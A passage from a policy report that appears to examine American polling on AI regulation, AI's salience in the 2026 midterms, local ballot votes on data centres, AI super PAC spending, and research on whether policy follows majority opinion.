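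The AI Policy Institute also has a stake in the results of its polls. In January 2026 it surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten House districts and announced in *New Polling* that voters "want lawmakers to act". It described the respondents as battleground voters, whose representatives have the most reason to worry about reelection.

Groups that favour innovation can also choose what to emphasise. The technology think tank ITIF (2024) publicised a survey of more than 2,000 adults with a pollster's comment that Americans were "deeply divided" between excitement and worry. The survey also found that worry, anxiety and fear had increased over the year.

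Even a research institute that isn't campaigning on an issue can overstate a survey result. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. It found that 72 percent chose 6 or above, while about 57 percent chose 8 or above. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) uses the 72 percent figure to conclude that the public shares the administration's view of AI as a must-win competition, calling the answer "a resounding yes". A year later, Pew Research Center offered verbal ratings instead of a number scale and found that 43 percent considered US leadership extremely or very important. Opinion may have changed in between, but a 6 out of 10 is closer to Pew's "somewhat important" than to the "crucial" in RAND's title.

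One way to check for a sponsor's influence is to compare its poll with one from a pollster that has no stake in the issue. In June 2026, Pew and the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, both asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI. The institute found 56 percent concerned and 18 percent excited, while Pew found 52 percent and 9 percent. A poll slanted toward concern would not be expected to find twice Pew's share of excited people, but the answer options differed, so the comparison doesn't prove the institute neutral.

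### Questions that include the objections

The June survey was partly an attempt to answer the sceptic. The AI Policy Institute says it paired most options with their strongest objection and asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 to 78 percent:

| Proposal or choice | For oversight (%) | Against (%) | Objection in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78 | 8 | None |
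| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71 | 13 | Slower innovation, too much government control |
| A focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69 | 19 | Staying ahead of foreign competitors |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68 | 20 | Red tape, slower innovation |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65 | 22 | None |
| A formal review process before release | 65 | 19 | Red tape, slower innovation, government control |
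| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62 | 24 | Companies understand the technology best |
| National security testing by government experts | 59 | 23 | Government influence over companies, slower development |

The most quoted result, 78 to 8, comes from a question that included no argument against regulation. It described the standards as preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control, and the alternative was to leave all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Few officials defend quite such a minimal approach. The 69 percent result is more informative because that question included the administration's own reason for moving fast.

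National security testing, which the government already does with companies' consent, had the support of 59 percent of voters, while 71 percent supported the bill that would force companies to test. If voters had been weighing how much power each proposal gave the government, the voluntary testing would probably have been more popular. The gap was largest among Democrats, of whom 56 percent supported the testing and 72 percent the bill. They may have been put off by the testing question, which began with the work of the Trump administration. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that the size of the majority "depends on the question".

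Support for a ban depends even more on the wording. When the alternative was no regulation, voters preferred a temporary ban on building more powerful AI by 63 to 17 percent. When the alternative was mandatory standards, only 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the standards. Support for banning new data centres in the respondent's own community fell from 57 percent when the alternative was data centres without AI guardrails to 38 percent when it was data centres with them.

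The institute also asked about *preemption*, meaning a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. Twenty percent would let states set their own rules, 50 percent would let them do so until Congress passes a law, 16 percent (20 percent of Republicans) would not let them regulate AI, and 14 percent weren't sure. The institute emphasises that 70 percent want states to keep some authority, but the 50 percent might accept preemption once Congress had acted, which would bring support for it to 66 percent. Voters clearly reject barring the states while there is no federal law. The question gave no arguments, so it doesn't show how many would change their minds after hearing that fifty sets of rules could burden a start-up.

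Some of the poll's limits come from its sample rather than its wording. The respondents came from opt-in panels supplied over two days by Cint, a marketplace for survey respondents. The poll interviewed 1,007 people, but its margin of error is 4.2 points, which by the usual calculation is what a perfect random sample of about 540 would give. Weighting reduced the share of respondents who had not voted for Trump or Harris from nearly a quarter to about 7 percent, and doubled the influence of the 55 Hispanic respondents. Support for the testing bill was 83 percent among people aged 65 and over but only 46 percent among those under 35. Younger voters may really be less supportive, or more of them may have clicked at random for the reward, which pulls any result towards an even split. The institute gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, but those checks catch only some of the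 people who click at random.

In 2023 the institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions word for word and got similar results. This is reassuring about the panel, but it doesn't show whether different wording would have changed the answers.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave people much more information before asking for their views. In July and August 2025 it showed 1,202 adults a briefing on each proposal and the best arguments on both sides, which experts from each camp had reviewed. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that 79 percent then favoured making AI programs pass a government-run test before anyone uses them for important decisions in areas such as healthcare and banking. Republicans (84 percent) were slightly more favourable than Democrats (81 percent). The University of Maryland reports that people were receptive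 to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but still favoured the proposals.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is good evidence that support doesn't collapse once people hear the other side. But its briefing compared the approach to testing new drugs, which is a flattering comparison, and the proposal concerned software that makes decisions about people rather than frontier models. The survey also used opt-in panels, including Cint's, and had a response rate of 7.9 percent.

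### Experiments with random assignment

Two polls with different wording usually differ in their respondents and dates as well. Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents to each version, so that the groups differ only by chance. The AI Policy Institute's methods note mentions such experiments, but the institute's tables show that all the respondents answered both data centre questions. The 19-point fall is therefore the difference between the same people's answers to two questions, and answering one may have affected how they answered the other.

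Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report the largest experiment of this kind on AI regulation discussed here. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, including 2,012 Americans. Each person chose between two imaginary proposals nine times. Each proposal had a randomly assigned goal (protecting people's safety or promoting innovation), rule-maker (government or technology firms) and level (national or international). The researchers could infer from these choices that safety mattered more, without anyone having to say so.

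Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than proposals aimed at innovation. About 43 percent of the pairs had the same goal on both sides, so they couldn't show a preference between the goals. The whole gap must come from the other 57 percent, where it was about 21 points (12 ÷ 0.57). When a safety proposal was paired with an innovation proposal, then, safety won by roughly 60 to 40.

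That is a clear preference for safety, but a much weaker one than Gallup's 80 to 9. The average covers seven countries, and Americans were among the three groups with the strongest preference for safety. Inattention also shrinks the gap, since 44 percent of the Americans failed a demanding attention check and people who passed had slightly stronger preferences. Even so, the experiment suggests that single-question polls exaggerate how one-sided opinion is when people have to weigh several features of a policy.

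Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people chose the first proposal 56 percent of the time, whatever it contained. Random assignment cancels out this preference in their experiment, but the preference could bias an ordinary poll. The AI Policy Institute's published questionnaire lists the lighter approach first in all five choices between oversight and a lighter approach. If voters saw the options in that order, the bias would have reduced support for oversight.

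Experiments on messages have mostly found small effects. Before ChatGPT's release, Zhang and Dafoe randomly gave some people a short news article about the arms race with China, then asked about military investment and cooperation. An article in favor of heavy investment to stay ahead made little difference. One in which Elon Musk warned of catastrophic war reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent, but one with a similar warning from Stephen Hawking did little. Chance may partly explain the Musk result, since only one of the three articles had much effect and the two warnings were so similar. Everyone, including those who got no article, had also read that an arms race was beginning, which may already have influenced their answers.

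A newer experiment suggests that rivalry affects the policies people want for a rival's technology more than those they want for their own. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu described a technology to 199 Americans and asked whether the government should encourage or restrict its use. Advanced technology scored 3.5 when it was American and 2.6 when a competing country owned it. American technology scored no higher when it was advanced than when it was not. This was a small pilot study, so the result is tentative.

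A pollster who mentions extinction probably makes people a little more worried about AI, but not enough to turn an indifferent public into an alarmed one. Frightening language is therefore unlikely to explain the majorities for regulation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested warnings about extinction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading five headlines about existential threats raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently change their concern about present harms.

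Warnings about extinction are also a poor way to get people to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18, fifteen times each, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public on AI risk, so they had no obvious interest in finding that their gravest warning was the weakest. But their method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether the top ones would change anyone's mind about a law.

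### What changes with the wording and what does not

More Americans want oversight of AI than oppose it, whether surveys ask them to agree or disagree with a statement, choose between options, read both sides' arguments or pick between randomly generated proposals. No single flaw in the surveys explains all of these results, since people's tendency to agree with statements doesn't affect forced choices, and a sponsor's wording can't affect an academic experiment.

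Support across the parties is nearly as firm. The AI Policy Institute found that 72 percent of both Democrats and Republicans supported the testing bill. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left–right ideology made no difference to whether people wanted AI regulation.

Agreement weakens once people have to choose how to regulate. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats favoured coordinating with other countries, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently. Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment had no clear preference between national and international rules. The AI Policy Institute found that 55 percent of voters, but only 49 percent of Republicans, supported shared international standards after reading both sides' arguments. A lawmaker could cite the polls as a reason to do something about AI safety, but not as proof that voters want a particular treaty, licence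 or ban.

The exact percentages are the least reliable findings. Results from the institute's eight questions differed by as much as 19 points, even though the same people answered them over the same two days. That spread is much wider than the margin of error would suggest. A figure of 70 percent support for "AI regulation" could easily have been 60 or 80 percent with different wording.

These designs also don't measure how much people care, because a respondent gives up nothing by ticking "strongly support". Voters may treat AI quite differently when they have to rank it against the cost of living.

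## Votes, ballot measures and campaign money in 2026

Each person has only one vote for each office, and that vote has to reflect their views on every issue. *Salience* is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote. If AI has low salience, a majority can want safety rules for years without any member of Congress losing a seat for ignoring that majority. The elections of 3 November 2026 were the first national test of AI's salience to voters.

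### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

Few Americans saw AI as a top priority for the federal government at the end of 2025, but the share grew considerably during 2026. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks people to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7 percent picked AI. The share was 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October, according to Navigator's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No other issue it tested grew as much over the year. The increase followed the attack on Hugging Face and coincided with the public quarrel between Trump and the AI executives. But candidates were also advertising about data centres in those months, so the timing doesn't show which of these made people care more.

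Twenty-one percent of respondents put AI among their five priorities, level with crime and taxes but well behind healthcare (41 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent) and inflation (61 percent). In the same poll, 66 percent wanted more regulation of AI, so at least 45 percent of respondents wanted more regulation but didn't put AI among their five priorities.

Being among someone's top five issues is also a weak sign of priority. If everyone picked five issues, the 21 percent who picked AI accounted for only about 4 percent of all picks. Very few people name AI when pollsters ask for a single issue. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues combined.

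The lowest figure comes from a post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, told a Newsweek webinar on 10 November that AI was "literally the bottom option", at 1 percent, among the things that drove people's votes. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents still placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

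### How much one percent can change

Suppose that 1 percent of voters decide on AI alone, and that 80 percent of them choose the candidate who wants stricter rules. The margin between the candidates then moves by

1 percent × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.6 percentage points.

In a House race with 300,000 votes, 3,000 people would choose a candidate based on AI. One candidate would get 2,400 of those votes and the other 600, giving the first a net gain of 1,800. That would change the winner only in a very close race.

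Even 0.6 points may be too high, because that figure is right only if these people would have split evenly had AI not been an issue. If they already leaned the same way by 60 to 40, AI moved the margin by only 0.4 points. But in a poll of 1,000 people, 1 percent is ten people, so the true share could easily be somewhat higher. If it were 3 percent, an 80–20 split would move the margin by 1.8 points, enough to matter in more races but not to produce a national landslide.

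A more serious problem with the 1 percent figure is that AI can affect a vote that is counted under another issue. Someone who blames a new data centre for her electricity bill will probably tell a pollster that the cost of living decided her vote. A question that asks for only one reason can't detect this, and most campaigns that talked about AI in 2026 connected it with prices.

### The Democratic victory

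*The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports that the Democrats won their biggest majority in Congress in half a century. They also won the Republican-held governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three states with many data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that all three winners had taken a hard line on data centres.

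Navigator Research polled 3,000 midterm voters about the reasons for their votes. Xu and colleagues report that inflation and the cost of living motivated the most people, while healthcare, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also played a part. Voters preferred the progressive position on AI to the conservative one by a double-digit margin, according to Navigator's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026). But they did the same on nearly every major issue, even immigration, so this result doesn't show that AI in particular contributed to the Democratic victory.

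The Democrats went into the election with an advantage on AI that Rasmussen Reports called significant. In a September survey of 1,074 likely voters, 64 percent said the government needed to regulate AI and 26 percent preferred to leave it to the free market, according to the pollster's *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. But about half the adults in ABC's October poll trusted neither party to handle AI, so the Democrats' advantage was limited to people who trusted one of the parties.

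### Forty-one votes on data centres

Voters had a more direct say on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that companies need to train and run AI models. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 41 local measures on the November ballot, including 21 in Ohio and 7 in Illinois. Opponents of development won 40. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects.

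The measures varied in strength. In Ohio, Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centres, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. Some of the Illinois votes were advisory. One Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million, but it applies only to one undeveloped site in Janesville, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

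These 41 places aren't a random sample of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot when a developer has proposed a project or residents have organised against it. Some disputes never reach the ballot. In Mason, Michigan, opponents submitted 700 signatures against a data centre ordinance they considered too weak, and the city council repealed it instead of holding a vote.

Polls suggest that opposition is common elsewhere too. In a May Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Trapnell reports an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of midterm voters opposed building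 data centres in their communities.

Opponents' wins in 40 of 41 votes don't mean that opposition was close to unanimous, because a 70 to 30 split in most towns would let them win nearly everywhere. Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371, or 66 percent to 34, earlier in the year to require public approval for large tax-subsidised developments.

### Whether people were voting about AI risk

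Most of the reasons opponents gave concerned the local effects of data centres rather than what AI systems might do. Trapnell lists water, electricity and land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on local grids. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, found anger over utility costs and pollution. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot* gives similar motives for the petition drives. In Monterey Park, California, where voters banned data centres in June, residents had complained of noise, air pollution and higher electricity rates, according to *Governing* magazine.

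The same objections would apply to a data centre that stored only family photographs. The limits voters adopted depend on a building's power use, cost or location, not on what its computers do. They also don't make AI models safer, because a company that can't build in Piqua can train the same model elsewhere.

A higher electricity bill might count as an AI risk in the broadest sense, but it is far from a catastrophic one. People also seem to treat the two separately. In October, Navigator asked respondents to pick their top two concerns about AI from a list that included higher energy costs. The most common choice, at 44 percent, was safety and security, which covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity. The economy and the effects on society followed at 35 percent each, and energy costs were not among the top three.

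There is some evidence that wider unease about AI contributes to the opposition to data centres. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the Newsweek webinar, argued that it influenced how people saw them, although he didn't consider the complaints about bills and water irrational. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups described data centres as "soulless" places where nobody works, and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. When he explained that data centres support GPS and Netflix, participants replied that those already worked fine.

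The AI Policy Institute's June poll suggests the same thing, since some voters dropped their support for a local ban once the alternative included AI guardrails. AI guardrails wouldn't reduce noise from cooling fans, so some of those voters must have been thinking of the technology itself, unless they took "guardrails" to include protection for their bills and water. A pollster could separate the motives by asking a random half of a sample about a building for AI and the other half about an identical building for ordinary cloud storage.

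On the present evidence, local costs explain most of the opposition, so the 40 victories can't be counted as 40 votes for safety standards. They are still a rejection of part of the pursuit of AI dominance, because leading the world in AI requires many data centres. In August, Trump wrote that communities would refuse them only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". Persily saw little difference between how Republicans and Democrats voted on the measures.

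### What the advertisements were about

Campaigns spent heavily on ads about AI and data centres, though estimates of the total vary. Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centres. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) reports about $60 million in spending on ads that mentioned AI or holding technology companies to account. Tech Oversight, which campaigns for regulation of those companies, acknowledges that it probably missed some ads because its monitoring service doesn't cover every station or record streaming television.

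Its researchers found such ads in 136 races for Congress or governor between July and the end of October, compared with two ads mentioning "Big Tech" from 2020 to 2024. They counted 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns. The ads appeared in every toss-up race for governor and in 86 percent of the toss-up Senate races.

The search terms included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but not "artificial intelligence" or "superintelligence", so the count doesn't measure how many candidates warned about losing control of AI. Some ads warned of AI's dangers, but ads most commonly linked technology companies to the cost of living or corruption in Washington. In Alaska, for instance, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola blamed data centres for rising bills.

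Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them, so the 125 Democratic campaigns that used this one must have had good evidence that it worked. Their use of it is reasonable evidence that strategists believed it worked. But campaigns also copy each other, and a message can test well without changing many votes.

A few candidates and groups campaigned on AI policy itself. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election and linked it to jobs and affordability. He proposed a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). He won. The Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants stronger regulation, backed him and ran ads about candidates' positions on AI in four other states.

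### The AI super PACs

The best-funded groups in the dispute over AI rules mostly avoided mentioning AI. These were *super PACs*, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) used Federal Election Commission filings to show that super PACs focused on AI had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by election day. The total excludes state elections, on which Meta's own political committees have concentrated.

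Most of the money came from two rival networks. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

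Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit connected with the network, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Brockman and Amodei, who both signed the September 2026 accord, had funded opposite sides of the campaign.

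The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. By Sledge's count, $21.3 million of that went toward supporting or opposing Alex Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. Bores, a New York State Assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Stan puts the spending slightly higher, at more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

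That result could disappoint both sides. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its opponent and lost. Leading the Future stopped the candidate it had singled out, but the winner also wanted AI safety rules. Because the top two candidates both supported such rules, the primary can't show that voters rejected regulation.

The New York contest also distorts the national totals. White found that $50.2 million of AI money benefited Democrats and $28.8 million benefited Republicans, but money spent for or against one Democrat in a primary apparently counts as benefiting Democrats. Without the $21.3 million, the Democratic total is $28.9 million, almost the same as the Republican one.

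After the primaries, the networks largely avoided close races. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

Spending on safe seats can make a committee look more successful than it is. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, whose methods the AI networks copied, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

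AI money did poorly in the competitive races too. This table adds the New York primary to some of the contests covered in White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

| Race | AI money | Spender | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores, about $15 million for him | Leading the Future against, Public First for | Bores lost |
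| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Alliance for a Better Future | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Public First | Marques lost in November |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
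| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Public First | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, $612,000 against her in November | Leading the Future for, Guardrails Alliance against | Buckhout lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Public First | Ricketts won |

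The South Carolina figure is a range because White and Stan give different counts. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran an ad in the Kansas Senate race that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

Six of the seven Republicans in the November races lost, regardless of which side had helped or attacked them. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but its own candidate in Alabama also lost. The simplest explanation is that 2026 was a bad year for Republicans. The AI super PACs also spent relatively little. Curi reports that Elon Musk alone gave more than $400 million to various causes in the midterms, about five times their combined spending.

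### Did a backlash decide any races?

Several journalists concluded that anger about AI helped the Democrats win. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Aronoff (2026) saw signs of this in the Democrats' surprise win in New Jersey's 2nd district, discussed in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*

South Carolina and Ohio probably support this reading best. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Senator Graham after running ads that called Graham "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, where 21 communities were voting on data centres, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and accused him of giving away $2.5 billion to outside corporations. Brown won even though the cryptocurrency industry had spent $64 million to stop him.

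Newsweek offers a more systematic argument. It rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were boosters. That 87 percent means little without the share of boosters among all House Republicans. If that share were 80 percent, 15 House Republicans picked at random would include about 12 boosters on average.

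The scores on data centres also follow party lines closely, averaging 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. Voters removed many Republicans that year, so they were bound to remove many supporters of data centres, even if the issue did not affect their votes. A fairer test would compare Republicans in equally competitive districts who had taken different positions on AI.

The rival explanation is that voters were tired of Trump and of high prices. Most voters appeared "exhausted and exasperated" by the president, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). Edwards-Levy (2026), in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, describes a Democratic coalition that was united in opposing him but disagreed about which issues mattered most. Xu and colleagues found that former Trump voters who switched to the Democrats were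 particularly likely to describe their vote as a vote against Trump.

This explanation fits the national result better because it accounts for Democratic gains in places where data centres were not a prominent issue, and it agrees with what voters told pollsters of both parties. The local measures also support it. If Republicans and Democrats opposed data centres in similar numbers, many people must have voted both to restrict a data centre and for a Republican, so for them, at least, the issue was not a reason to change parties.

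The two explanations overlap. The Democratic consultant Larry Huynh told Newsweek that the "election was about costs and corruption", and that people had watched data centre builders collect tax breaks while their own electricity bills went up. On this account, data centres gave the Democrats a local example of complaints that voters already had. Data centres may well have added a point or so to the Democratic vote in places like northern Ohio, where people could see the construction, but nobody has yet separated that effect from the general swing against the Republicans.

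Politicians may react to the issue without knowing whether it decided any race. Andrew Mamo, a campaign adviser at the webinar, said that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Mamo took their shift as a sign of growing public resistance, though he hadn't seen either man's private polling.

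## Why policy and majority opinion differ

American majorities often fail to get the policies they want, so the gap between public opinion and federal policy on AI may need less explaining than it seems to. Political scientists have measured how often this happens on many other issues, and their results provide a baseline for AI.

### How often majorities get their way

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared answers to 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a particular change in federal policy, with whether the change happened within four years. Changes that a narrow majority favoured happened about 30 percent of the time, and changes that 80 percent of the public favoured happened only about 43 percent of the time.

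By that standard, a safety law that 80 percent of Americans want would be more likely to fail than to pass. The dispute over AI is also less than four years old. Gallup found 80 percent support for safety rules in spring 2025, so the test's four-year window would run until 2029.

Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement on his first day in office, although most Americans wanted to keep safety rules. The political system's resistance to change can explain why Congress hasn't passed a law, but it can't explain this revocation.

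The states do little better. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found in 2012 that specific state policies matched majority opinion only about half the time. Matsusaka (2025) found that individual legislators voted with the majority 66 percent of the time. Policy matches opinion more often on issues people care about, according to *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later study of immigration and healthcare policy.

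### Whose opinions count

Gilens and Page also studied who influences policy. For each question, they scored which way powerful interest groups leaned and estimated support among middle-income people and among affluent people, meaning those at the 90th income percentile, whose households received about $146,000 a year.

Each of these measures predicted whether a policy changed when considered on its own. When Gilens and Page put them all in one model, the affluent and the interest groups kept nearly all their estimated influence, but that of average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03. In the model, a change that one in five affluent people favoured had an 18 percent chance of happening, compared with 45 percent for one that four in five favoured. The chance stayed near 30 percent however many middle-income people were in favour.

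Critics such as Branham, Soroka and Wlezien point out in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of middle-income and rich Americans agreed on 89.6 percent of these policies. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich won 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that could be due to chance. But changes that only the rich favoured were adopted 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for changes that only the middle favoured.

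If two groups nearly always agree, it is hard to determine statistically which of them the government follows. Bashir (2015) tested this with simulated data in which average citizens had about half as much influence as the affluent. Gilens and Page's method still gave an estimate of practically no influence for average citizens in more than a fifth of the trials.

*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) reanalysed the data without dividing the public by income and found that public support predicted policy change at least as well as business groups' positions did. Enns, who works at Cornell University and the survey company Verasight, also criticises Gilens's earlier studies, which looked only at policies where income groups differed by more than 10 points.

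An invented example shows what can go wrong when researchers select policies this way:

| Type of policy | Support among the poor | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| The rich like it more than the poor do | 30% | 40% |
| The rich like it more than the poor do | 50% | 50% |
| The rich like it less than the poor do | 50% | 20% |
| The rich like it less than the poor do | 70% | 30% |

Within each type, a policy is more likely to pass when more poor people support it. But if the four rows contain equal numbers of policies, the overall pass rate falls from 40 to 35 to 30 percent as support among the poor rises from 30 to 50 to 70 percent. Overall, the government seems to do the opposite of what the poor want. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

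The statistician Andrew Gelman doubts that the correction changes the political conclusion much. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”* (2026), he notes that policies still pass more often when the affluent like them more than other people do. Enns replies that this is an odd advantage, because it also applies to policies that most affluent people oppose.

Gilens and Page accept that ordinary people often get what they want, but they call this "democracy by coincidence" if the government is really following someone else. In the terms this report uses for AI policy, that would be congruence without responsiveness. *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (Gilens 2015) replies to an earlier criticism from Enns.

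None of this research measures how much influence technology billionaires have, because a household earning $146,000 a year is a poor proxy for a billionaire. Gilens and Page agree with Enns that interest groups influence policy. But Gilens and Page's model, which included the public, the affluent and interest groups, explained only 7.4 percent of the variation in policy outcomes.

### The thermostat and quiet politics

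Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared public opinion on government spending to a thermostat. When a pollster asks whether the government should do more, people compare what they want with what they have:

*R* = *P\** − *P*.

Here *P\** is the amount of policy people want, *P* is the amount they have, and *R* is how much more they want. If officials respond by doing more, *P* rises and *R* falls.

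Annenberg's question about whether the government has done "too little" on AI measures something like the gap between how much regulation people want and how much exists. A strong safety law should therefore reduce the share of people who answer "too little", even if nobody's ideal amount of regulation changed. The gap can also grow while the government does nothing, because people may want more rules as AI becomes more capable.

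In the thermostatic model, public opinion responds to policy only if people notice what the government does. The share of Annenberg respondents who answered "too little" hardly changed after Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary model testing. Either few people noticed the order or it fell well short of what they wanted.

Officials also may not respond to public opinion if voters aren't watching. Culpepper (2010) studied the rules for corporate control in Europe and Japan and concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Managers have the most influence when an issue gets little public attention, a situation he calls *quiet politics*.

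American evidence supports the same conclusion. The political scientist Mark Smith studied 2,364 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, took a position. According to the policy journal American Affairs, the Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. Culpepper's later article *Quiet politics in tumultuous times* concludes that quiet politics has survived the rise of populism. AI companies could therefore lose a public fight over a safety law and still strongly influence how an agency defines an adequate test.

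### Low salience

If few people choose candidates based on AI policy, officials can ignore what everyone else tells pollsters. If this explanation is right, officials will move toward majority opinion as public attention grows, starting with the issues voters notice most.

Between December 2025 and October 2026, the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities tripled. Over the same period, Trump, who had started with no testing scheme, introduced a voluntary one and then reached an accord that included outside audits. Rugaber and colleagues report that the 29 September meeting that produced the accord was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. Trump also said the executives had agreed to reduce local opposition to data centres by giving more money to schools or cutting energy costs. Data centres were the AI issue on which voters would soon have a direct say.

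The timing doesn't prove that voters' concern prompted the accord, because the attack on Hugging Face and the executives' own warnings could have prompted it even if no voter had cared. Even after that rise in attention, there was no binding rule.

Low salience explains why officials can safely defy a majority, but not why they would want to. A politician with no view on AI would still have reason to side with 80 percent of the public, even if only 1 percent based their vote on the issue.

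### Industry influence

Companies can give officials a reason to resist AI regulation by funding their campaigns, supplying them with expertise and lobbying them regularly. If industry influence explains the gap between policy and majority opinion, policy is likely to match what the most politically active companies want and to change when their positions change.

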